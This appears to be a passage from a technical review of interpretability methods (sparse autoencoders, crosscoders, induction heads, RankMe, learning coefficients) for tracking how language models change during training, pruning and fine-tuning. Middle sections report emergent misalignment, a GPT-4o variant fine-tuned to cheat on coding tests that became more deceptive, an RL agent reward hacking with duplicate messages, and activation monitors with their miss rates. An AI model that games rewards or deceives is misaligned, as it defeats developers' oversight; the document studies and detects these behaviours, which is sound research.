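Four models with 31 million parameters were then trained on 10 billion tokens each. Three differed only in the learning rate of the output weights, and the fourth had half the usual warm-up. The table groups latents by decoder length. Persistent latents stay strong throughout training, and early-decaying latents are strongest near the start.

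| Learning rate of output weights | Warm-up steps | Persistent | Early-decaying | Median peak step | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 1,430 | 87.5% | 0% | 128 | 3.405 |
| 1× | 1,430 | 40.3% | 21.9% | 64 | 3.381 |
| 1× | 715 | 1.1% | 44.2% | 64 | 3.350 |
| 4× | 1,430 | 0.3% | 67.5% | 32 | 3.369 |

Halving the warm-up didn't change the median peak or the step at which decoder lengths changed fastest, which suggests that the end of the warm-up doesn't set the timing by itself. But the models had checkpoints only at steps 512, 1,024 and 2,048 in the relevant period, so a moderate shift would have gone unnoticed. The experiment also concerns output weights, whereas the latents Ge and colleagues followed are in a middle layer. Nobody has yet repeated their crosscoder analysis with a different warm-up, so the learning rate remains a possible cause of the turn in those latents.

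The table also gives unusually direct evidence that a population of latents can reflect how a model was trained. The shares of persistent and early-decaying latents varied greatly with the learning rate, even though the final losses were almost equal. Only one model was trained per setting, so chance could account for some of the differences, but the trend across the three learning rates is clear.

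However, He and colleagues warn that these shares are sensitive to the rules that define the groups. The shares also depend on which checkpoints the crosscoder includes. In Pythia-1B, 24% of latents were early-decaying when the checkpoints started at step 0, but only 0.02% when they started at step 256. Researchers would therefore need to use the same checkpoints and rules for every model they compare.

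### Latents and grammatical ability

Decoder length doesn't show whether a latent affects what the model can do, so Ge and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The teachers near the desk". They estimated each latent's effect on the answer at every checkpoint and ranked latents by their average effect.

Removing a few tens of the top latents was enough to destroy the model's performance, and keeping only those latents was enough to restore it. Random latents had much less effect. The latents with the largest effects changed during training. In the example above, latents for plural nouns appeared first, and latents that mark phrases like "near the desk" appeared later. For the more difficult task of indirect object identification, removing the top latents reduced performance, but keeping only them didn't restore it.

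Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measure when each latent matters most. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on two or three checkpoints at a time. A latent's indirect effect, IE, is how much setting it to zero shifts the model's preference from the correct word to the wrong one. Its relative indirect effect at checkpoint *c* is

$$\text{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|IE_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |IE_i^{c'}|}$$

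If the effects at three checkpoints are 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the scores are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The formula uses absolute values, so a latent with effects of 0.4 and −0.4 at two checkpoints scores 0.5 at both, even though it helped at one and hurt at the other.

In Pythia-1B, the important latents became more general. The scores below are for checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
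|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed level. The latent for prepositions became important only after accuracy had levelled off, so the latents behind an ability can keep changing while a benchmark score stays the same. Bayazit and colleagues labelled the latents by hand and estimated their effects from gradients, so the trend is more reliable than the interpretation of any single latent.

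### Evidence from outside Pythia

Most of this work relies on Pythia because few other models have enough early checkpoints. The table lists findings from other model families.

| Result in Pythia | Evidence from other models |
|---|---|
| Many latents emerge near step 1,000 | Same timing in one Stanford GPT-2 model |
| Features form gradually and directions drift late | Similar in Stanford GPT-2 small and medium, apart from an early disruption in the small model |
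| Important latents shift from word fragments to grammatical classes | Similar in OLMo-1B; in BLOOM-1B, latents for one language give way to latents shared by several |
| About 50 latents persist through training | None |
| Output weights reorganise early | Similar share of training in OLMo-2-7B, but compatible with chance (*p* = 0.12) |

The disruption in Stanford GPT-2 small affected the measure used by Xu and colleagues. Early in training, almost all activations briefly pointed in the same direction, so random examples were nearly as similar as the top examples and every latent's score fell close to zero. A researcher looking only at the scores might have concluded that the model had lost its features.

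Ge and colleagues found the same turn near step 1,000 in two more seeds of Pythia-160M, and again when they trained the crosscoder on different text, so chance and the choice of text are unlikely to explain it. The GPT-2 result extends this finding to another architecture and dataset, but the same step number doesn't necessarily mean the same amount of data or the same point in the warm-up.

### Whether any statistic foretold an ability

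In all of these studies, researchers matched latents to abilities retrospectively. Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy. Ge and colleagues ranked latents by their effects over all of training, and Xu and colleagues chose each latent's examples at the final checkpoint. Stecher and colleagues used an early checkpoint to predict which latents would last, but they did not predict what the model would learn to do.

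The closest result to an early sign comes from a measure that doesn't use latents. In Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict from the final activation whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. The classifier was almost perfect by step 512, when the model's choice of verb was still no better than chance, so the activation contained the information before the model's output weights could express it.

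This means that an ability measured from a model's outputs can seem to appear later than the information behind it, so latents may appear before the ability even if they have no special predictive value. It also shows that an internal measure can change before behaviour does. But the researchers had to know which ability to look for and supply labelled examples of it. To improve on this, a count of latents would have to indicate an approaching ability that nobody had thought to test. Researchers could try this by training a crosscoder only on checkpoints up to a certain step, recording a prediction, and then continuing the pre-training run.

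## Changes in features after pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning or fine-tuning a trained model is a good way to test whether feature statistics can reveal how a model was trained, because the researcher knows what caused any change. The statistics should at least show that the model was altered, and ideally distinguish one kind of alteration from another.

### Which latents survive pruning

Borobia and colleagues pruned Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B by setting up to 60% of their weights to zero. They used two methods, magnitude pruning and Wanda. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input size, so it can keep a small weight that has a large input. They then trained new SAEs on the pruned models. A latent from the original model counts as surviving if it has a mutual-nearest-neighbour match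 in the pruned model's SAE at the usual threshold of 0.7.

With 30% of the weights removed, 79% of Gemma 2's latents survived Wanda and 21% survived magnitude pruning. In Gemma 3, the shares were 67% and 52%. But the method that preserved more latents did more harm to Gemma 3's predictions. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 64 to 822 with Wanda and to 333 with magnitude pruning.

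The most surprising result is that rarely active latents survived much more often than frequently active ones:

| Model, method and share of weights removed | Rarest fifth of latents | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, magnitude, 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3, magnitude, 50% | 22.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3, Wanda, 50% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2, magnitude, 30% | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.2, Wanda, 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% |

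Latents that activated more often tended to survive less often, with a rank correlation between activation frequency and survival of −0.8 or lower in 15 of 17 conditions. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common latents depend on weights that many features share, while rare latents depend on more specialised weights that pruning is less likely to disrupt together.

### Whether a shared seed explains the result

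Another possible explanation is an inference from Borobia and colleagues' method, not a published finding. They use seed 0 as the reference when comparing models, so the two SAEs in each comparison probably started from the same random weights. A latent that rarely fires gets few useful updates, so it may stay near its starting direction in both SAEs and match for that reason. Latents from different layers in Gemma Scope can match for the same reason.

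The match rates support this objection. Fewer than 4% of latents matched between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, but 52–84% matched between SAEs trained on Gemma 3 and on copies with 20% or 30% of the weights removed. A pruned copy can't resemble the original more than the original resembles itself, so something else must be making these SAEs similar, most likely a shared seed. Borobia and colleagues treat the gap as evidence that the effects of pruning are real, since the match rate after pruning is 18–29 times the rate between seeds, but that baseline doesn't control for a shared seed.

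Two other results support this. Gerasimov and colleagues found that frequent latents are *more* likely to recur when only the SAE's seed changes. And after magnitude pruning removed half of Gemma 3's weights, its perplexity was over a million, whereas guessing uniformly at random from its vocabulary would give about 262,000. It is hard to believe that 22.5% of the rarest features were intact in a model that damaged.

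Shared initialization can't fully explain the matches, however. Only 1.2% of Gemma 3's latents survived when magnitude pruning removed 60% of the weights, so matches also depend on the model's activations. A better control would train two SAEs on the unpruned model with the same seed but different text. If rare latents matched more often there too, pruning wouldn't be the reason they do.

### Survival and causal importance

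Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving latents affect the model's predictions more. They removed the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched latents one at a time and used KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, to measure how much the predictions changed. In unpruned Gemma 3, the averages were 0.695 and 0.696, and the two groups differed by at most 1.2% in any model. The researchers conclude that survival doesn't predict causal importance.

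This is weak evidence, because the procedure as described replaces the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, minus one latent, and compares the resulting output with the original. The SAE for unpruned Gemma 3 left 37% of the variance unexplained, so the reconstruction alone probably changes the predictions a good deal. The average latent fires on only 0.7% of tokens, so removing one should add very little to that change. The two averages may therefore be almost equal because both mostly measure reconstruction error. A fairer test would compare the output after removing a latent with the output from the full reconstruction.

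### Signals from the whole population

Researchers can avoid the seed problem by applying one SAE to both models. Borobia and colleagues did this with Gemma Scope's SAEs for the unpruned models:

| Model | L0 | Explained variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, unpruned | 11.4 | 0.989 | 64 |
| Gemma 3, magnitude, 50% | 4.5 | 0.923 | Over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 3, Wanda, 50% | 11.0 | 0.976 | 34,020 |
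| Gemma 2, unpruned | 89.4 | 0.733 | 410 |
| Gemma 2, magnitude, 30% | 52.9 | 0.631 | 2,359 |
| Gemma 2, Wanda, 50% | 111.9 | 0.627 | 904 |

L0 fell sharply under magnitude pruning, so a population statistic can reflect a large change to the weights. But under Wanda pruning, Gemma 3's perplexity rose about 530-fold while L0 barely changed, possibly because much of the damage arose after layer 12, where the SAE reads the activations. A researcher relying on L0 at that layer would have missed the damage, whereas measuring perplexity reveals it immediately and doesn't require an SAE.

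Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, also changes how active a fixed SAE's latents are. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks. After training on logical inference, activations at layer 22 had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 to their values before it, but the similarity between the lists of latent activities was only 0.557. Chopra concludes that the SAE reveals changes that are not apparent in the raw activations.

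However, raw cosine similarity can be high simply because activations have a large constant part. Suppose this part has length 5, and the part that varies between tokens has length 1 and is at right angles to it. If fine-tuning replaced the second part with something completely unrelated, the similarity would still be

$$\frac{5^2}{5^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.96$$

Subtracting the mean activation would reveal this change without an SAE. The SAE can also exaggerate small changes, because a JumpReLU latent drops to zero when its input falls just below the threshold.

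The drop in similarity is also a poor indicator of what the model learned. At layer 22, it was 0.708 after training on mathematics and 0.707 after training on refusing harmful requests. To tell the two kinds of training apart, Chopra had to look at which latents had changed.

### How crosscoders make shared latents look new

An SAE trained on the original model has no latents for features that fine-tuning creates. A crosscoder trained on both models can have such latents, and their decoder vectors for the original model should have length zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and found that the usual L1 penalty makes many shared latents look new. That penalty multiplies each latent's activity by the sum of its decoder lengths for the two models.

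One problem is complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent with an activity of 1 should add a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.1 to the base model's. If the base decoder vector has length *b* and the penalty weight is 0.3, the base model's part of the loss is

$$(0.1 - b)^2 + 0.3\,b$$

This is lowest at *b* = 0, so the latent appears to belong only to the chat model, even though the base model has a weaker version of the same feature.

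The other problem, latent decoupling, can occur even if a feature is equally strong in both models. A shared latent with an activity of 1 and two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with an activity of 1 and one decoder vector of length 1, also have a total penalty of 2. The crosscoder's penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and a researcher might conclude that fine-tuning removed one feature and added another when nothing had changed.

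To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues use latent scaling. They find the multiple β of a latent's contribution that best fits each model's activations. If latent *j* has activity $f_j$ and chat decoder vector $d_j^{chat}$, and $h^{base}$ is the base model's activation, the value for the base model is

$$\beta_j^{base} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{chat} - h^{base}(x_i) \rVert^2$$

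A $\beta^{base}/\beta^{chat}$ ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The ratio is also calculated separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction, which reveals decoupling, and for its reconstruction error, which reveals shrinkage. Most of the 3,176 latents that had looked exclusive to the chat model failed this test.

Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty and keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of tokens. This discourages decoupling, because two latents take up two places instead of the one a shared latent would take. Most of this crosscoder's apparently chat-only latents passed the test.

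These latents also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most specific to the chat model, added half of them at a time to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Adding the more specific half closed 50% of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's over the first nine tokens scored, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, decoder length didn't identify the important latents. Even the BatchTopK crosscoder can't show whether a latent is new or an old one that now fires on different text.

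*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a base model with two versions of it, one fine-tuned on example answers and the other trained by reinforcement learning. Most latents were shared in both comparisons, but the numbers of model-specific latents followed very different patterns. This difference could help identify how a model was trained. However, shrinkage and decoupling can also create model-specific latents, so latent scaling would be a useful check.

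### Latents linked to misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code or bad advice about one subject can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base model and applied it to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the latents by how much their average activity on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, averaged over nine misaligned models.

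Next, they steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents by adding a multiple of its decoder vector to the activations. This narrowed the list to ten latents that made the original model misaligned. Subtracting these latents made the misaligned models behave better. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, activates on quotes from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activation perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the advice and code datasets they examined. However, it was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though some of those models also gave misaligned answers.

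This procedure needs test prompts that already reveal the problem. When Wang and colleagues instead ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent came 58th, and three sarcasm latents were also in the top 100. Someone reading descriptions of the top 100 would probably have noticed these four, which is encouraging for finding problems that nobody has tested for. They would still have had to work out which of the 100 mattered.

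### False alarms among a million latents

Suppose a researcher tests a million latents and flags any whose change would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. If no latent has changed, the expected number of false alarms is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000$$

If 50 latents have really changed and the test finds them all, they make up less than 5% of the 1,050 flagged latents. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the researcher could lower the threshold to 0.05 divided by a million, or 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. A change would then have to be about 5.5 standard errors from zero to be flagged, instead of 3.3.

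Fine-tuning probably changes almost every latent slightly, so with enough text, nearly all of them would pass even a stricter threshold. A more useful test is whether a latent changed more than it would have in harmless training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) tests this by comparing each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on benign data from the same domain, so that changes that come only from the subject matter cancel out.

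Researchers can also decide in advance what to test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a group of directions before any misaligned fine-tuning, and argues that researchers must compare its effects with those of random subspaces of the same size. Wang and colleagues reduced the risk of chance findings by using steering as a second test of each candidate. Steering 1,000 latents could also produce some effects by chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation here because the same latents worked in several models and had the opposite effect when subtracted.

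A population statistic such as L0 or average token entropy needs only one test, but it can easily miss a change in a few latents. In the SAE that Wang and colleagues used, 64 of the 2.1 million latents are active on each token, so the average activation frequency is about 0.003%. If ten average latents became 100 times as frequent, they would account for an average of only 0.03 of the 64 active latents per token. A histogram of all the frequencies would look almost the same, even if those ten latents controlled whether the model was misaligned.

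### Reinforcement learning, reward hacking and forgetting

Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both mainly affect a few latents. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports this for Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning. For *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Du, Tang and colleagues trained one SAE on pooled activations from 13 checkpoints of a smaller Qwen model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. At a late layer, about ten latents accounted for most of the change. Latents for step breaks and the marks around formulas became more active, while those for the people, objects and units in a problem became less active.

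Adding the directions of the rising latents to the original model increased its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2% when answers had to be in the required format, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy changed much less when the grader ignored the format. So the training had mostly taught the model to put its answers in the required format, although one could infer this without an SAE by comparing accuracy with and without the format requirement.

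About 86% of the rise in these latents happened within the first 50 steps. Reasoning improved more slowly, and accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps. Because the latents tracked formatting, their early rise wasn't a sign that reasoning would improve.

In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the reward instead of doing what the developer wanted. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that earned a small reward for each message and started sending duplicates. While investigating, the researchers noticed that it also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. One SAE latent tracked the messages and another tracked the diary entries, and both behaviours became more common late in training. A text search gave similar counts, so the SAE was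 more useful for finding the behaviours than for measuring them.

Signals that combine many latents can also reflect reward hacking. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained a classifier on SAE latents to distinguish models fine-tuned on reward-hacking examples from those fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. They applied it to models it had not seen, whose training data contained between 5% and 90% reward-hacking examples. The classifier's average score generally rose with that percentage in all three model families, though it levelled off in Qwen. This is fairly direct evidence that latents can carry information about the composition of training data, at least if researchers already have examples of both extremes.

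The measure of change matters when studying forgetting. *From Weights to Features* (2026) studies models that learn several tasks in turn, and averages the absolute change in each latent from its value in the original model. Wang and colleagues instead averaged each latent's activity before taking the difference. If a latent rises by 2 on half the tokens and falls by 2 on the other half, its average activity doesn't change but its average absolute change is 2. Ranking latents by the change in their average activity would miss this one, even if the model had stopped using it for an old task.

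### Whether latents change before behaviour

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data. Activation of the toxic persona latent rose substantially with as little as 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was therefore more sensitive than the behavioural test. But each mixture produced a separate model, so this doesn't show that the latent's activation rises earlier during training.

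The latent's activation also rose in a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on coding tests. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive. So the latent may reveal problems that one test misses, though a wider range of behavioural tests can too.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested the timing directly by fine-tuning four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and checking them every ten steps. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. Their main monitor measures how far the average activation has moved along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking, which they identified before fine-tuning. This monitor doesn't use an SAE.

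On unseen datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. But it rarely gave advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the behaviour appeared, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four afterwards.

Monitors based on an SAE missed 31.8–41.9% of dangerous checkpoints, while one based only on the total distance the average activation had moved missed 24.0%. An SAE therefore isn't automatically better than a simpler measure. This SAE had only 256 latents, though, so the result is weak evidence about dictionaries with millions.

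Nghiem and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on dangerous and harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, training on the harmless answers moved the activations 72% as far along the seven directions as training on the dangerous ones did. Yet across all four models, fewer than 0.5% of answers were misaligned after training on harmless answers, compared with 7.4–26.4% after training on dangerous ones. A monitor that flagged every large change would therefore often raise false alarms during ordinary fine-tuning.

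## Comparison with circuit analysis and with other whole-network measures

One diagnostic measure is better than another if it gives earlier warning, raises fewer false alarms, takes less time to devise or apply, or shows what to repair. Earliness and false alarms have to be judged together, because a monitor that raises an alarm at every checkpoint never warns late but raises many false alarms. A measure can take months to devise but only seconds to apply, so the two times should be compared separately.

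### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known case in which researchers traced a sudden change during training to a circuit. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. A head in an early layer has recorded, at the position of "Dursley", that the previous token was "Mrs". A head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses this record to attend to "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. The induction head does this whatever the tokens are, so it works even on random sequences.

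*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning, which is how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text, by comparing the model's loss on the 50th and 500th tokens. Between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in models with more than one layer, then stayed level. During the same period, induction heads formed and the loss curve had a small bump. No scheduled change in the learning rate coincided with this period, whereas Pythia's warm-up may have caused latents to emerge near step 1,000.

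The two changes could still have had a common cause, such as the model learning to combine its layers. To test this, Olsson and colleagues made the circuit easier to form. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current token with a vector for each earlier token, called its key. The modified heads could mix a token's key $k_j$ with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

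where *s* is a learned number between 0 and 1. A single layer can then do the work of two. One-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, acquired it with this change, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For the largest models, the evidence is only a correlation across about 15 checkpoints.

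### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends mainly on how much text the model processes at each training step. If *B* is the number of sequences in a batch and *C* is the number of tokens in each, induction heads start to form after about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

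steps. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Model size made no significant difference. For models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986.

The formula was fitted to data, not derived from the mechanism, but a developer can apply it before training starts. It also gives a normal value to compare against, which most feature statistics lack. If induction heads were still missing long after the predicted step, the developer would have reason to look for a fault.

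Other experiments by Aoyama and colleagues suggest where to look. Induction heads never formed when sequences had 16 or fewer tokens. In partly artificial text, their formation depended on how often a token A reappears after an earlier pair A B (the frequency *f*), and how often B then follows again (the reliability *r*). The fitted boundary is

$$r = 0.156\,f^{-0.378}$$

B has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are such reappearances, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are. Missing induction heads could therefore mean that the training text has too little reliable repetition. These figures come from two-layer models reading 64 tokens at a time, so the exact boundary probably differs in larger models.

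Latents seem to be a later sign of the same ability. The formula predicts that the attention pattern begins at about step 390 in Pythia, whose batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. In the crosscoder that Ge and colleagues trained on Pythia-6.9B, most latents for repeated sequences appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the formula marks only the start of the pattern, and a latent in one middle layer may represent a more specialised kind of repetition. Still, a researcher who waited for those latents would probably have noticed the ability thousands of steps late.

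### Grokking on modular addition

Nanda and colleagues trained transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the possible pairs, and the networks needed about 10,000 passes through it (epochs) to succeed on the rest.

The algorithm resembles adding hours on a clock, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. The network turns each number *a* into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and represents it by its sine and cosine. If θ and φ are the angles for *a* and *b*, the network combines them using the identity

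$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

and gives each possible answer *c* a score based on $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This is 1 when *c* is correct, but a single frequency *k* can't reliably identify the right answer. At *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a multiple of 113. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 in total and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

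Nanda and colleagues base the two progress measures on the five key frequencies. To calculate restricted loss, they keep only the parts of the output that belong to those frequencies. For excluded loss, they remove those parts and measure the loss on the training examples. In the finished network, keeping only the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, which is good evidence that the circuit accounts for the network's success.

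| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400: memorisation | Falls | High | High |
| 1,400–9,400: circuit formation | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| 9,400–14,000: clean-up | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Both measures changed thousands of epochs before the jump, but calculating them at epoch 2,000 would have required knowing which five of the 56 possible frequencies the finished network would use. A measure of how unevenly the network uses the frequencies doesn't require that knowledge, but it rose sharply only during clean-up. The sum of the squared weights requires no knowledge of the circuit, and it fell throughout circuit formation. But weight decay can shrink weights for other reasons, so a researcher couldn't have concluded from a fall that the network was learning to add.

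### Circuits in larger models

Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis of modular addition took a lot of manual work, that their measures apply only to that task, and that they can't predict when a transition will happen. Later work has partly addressed the first two limits. Researchers can calculate a prefix-matching score for any transformer. This score measures how strongly an attention head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Ge and colleagues used gradients to find the latents behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-160M without working out the full algorithm. Their method identifies which latents matter but doesn't explain how they produce the answer, which Nanda and colleagues did for the parts of their network.

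The evidence is still weakest for prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that nearly all evidence linking internal changes to later behaviour is retrospective. It also describes circuits for recalling facts that form before models acquire factual knowledge, and attention to syntax that appears before grammatical ability. These cases show that internal structure can give early warning of an ability, but researchers had already chosen which ability to study.

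Forecasts based on circuits and features should also be compared with forecasts that don't use the model's internals. One method in the survey fine-tunes small models on a task, which makes the ability appear in less capable models than usual. It then extrapolates from how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. This method predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Another method predicts reward hacking from signs such as falling output diversity, with an AUROC of 0.82. The predictor by Stecher and colleagues had similar AUROCs, but predicting which latents would last is much less useful to a developer.

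### RankMe and the spectrum of activations

RankMe estimates how many directions a model's activations spread across. Researchers run many texts through the model, collect the activation at the last token of each, and calculate the share $p_i$ of the variance that lies along each of a set of perpendicular axes. Then

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four equal shares give a RankMe of 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. A related measure, the eigenspectrum slope, is the exponent α in $\sigma_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the variance along the axis with rank *i*. A larger α means fewer axes hold most of the variance.

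*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found three phases in the training of Pythia and OLMo models that aren't visible in the steadily falling loss. RankMe first drops sharply while the learning rate is rising. It then grows two- to threefold while the model's predictions increasingly match how often short phrases occur in the training data. Finally it falls again as variance concentrates along the main axes. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came in this last phase.

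This match between phases and abilities is a correlation that Li and colleagues found after the fact. It would be hard to use as a warning, because one can't tell that RankMe has peaked until it has fallen for a while. Not every ability follows the same pattern, since accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both later phases.

A simplified model helps explain the phases. It reproduced all three when some tokens were more common than others and it had fewer dimensions than tokens. The last phase disappeared when all tokens were equally common, so RankMe can reflect a property of the training data, at least in this simple setting. But both conditions hold for almost every language model, so observing the usual phases gives little information about a particular dataset, while a missing phase would give more.

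During the later training of a Llama-based model, RankMe rose with fine-tuning on example answers and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but fell with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. The fall accompanied a loss of variety in the model's answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more mathematics problems with 16 attempts each, but the earlier version solved more with 256. The direction of change in RankMe may therefore be a clue to how a developer trained a model, though the evidence comes from one sequence of training stages. According to another version of the abstract, listed under Lajoie, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), models adapt best to fine-tuning around the end of the first compression phase, well before their accuracy on factual questions peaks.

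When a few axes dominate, RankMe changes little with the number of smaller axes. If one axis holds 90% of the variance and 100 others share the rest equally, RankMe is about 2.2. With 200 smaller axes, it rises only to about 2.4. Yet the smaller axes can matter a great deal. Removing the ten largest axes from Pythia-1B left its accuracy on SciQ almost unchanged (84% before, 85% after), but keeping only those ten reduced it to 23%, about the same as guessing.

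The calculation of effective rank also varies between papers. The version that Yuan and colleagues include for reinforcement learning uses singular values (the spread along each axis) instead of their squares. Two axes with singular values of 3 and 1 have an effective rank of about 1.75 by that formula and 1.38 by RankMe, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable.

### The local learning coefficient

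The LLC measures how broad the loss landscape is around a solution, and it can also be read as a count of the directions in which the weights can't move freely. A direction adds ½ if the loss rises with the square of the distance moved along it, ¼ if the loss rises with the fourth power, and nothing if the weights can move along it without changing the loss. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) gives *d*/2 as the value for a regular model with *d* parameters, where the data fix every direction. A neural network's value is lower because many different weight settings compute the same function.

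To estimate it, researchers start from the trained weights *w*\*, repeatedly take small steps with added random noise, and record the loss *L* at each new setting *w*. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big)$$

where *n* is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low losses. An extra term of strength γ keeps the samples near *w*\*. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the compromise in choosing γ. The samples should cover the whole basin around the solution but not reach neighbouring ones.

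The result depends on this choice. For a quadratic loss with curvature μ in one direction, that direction adds

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{x}{1+x}, \qquad x = \frac{n\beta\mu}{\gamma}$$

If *x* is 9, the contribution is 0.45. Making γ ten times larger reduces it to 0.24, even though the model hasn't changed. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking* (2025), the estimates needed tuning to be numerically stable, and the settings varied between experiments, with the number of sampling steps ranging from 400 to 2,000. So the LLC doesn't require choosing a dictionary width, but it has other settings that can change the estimate.

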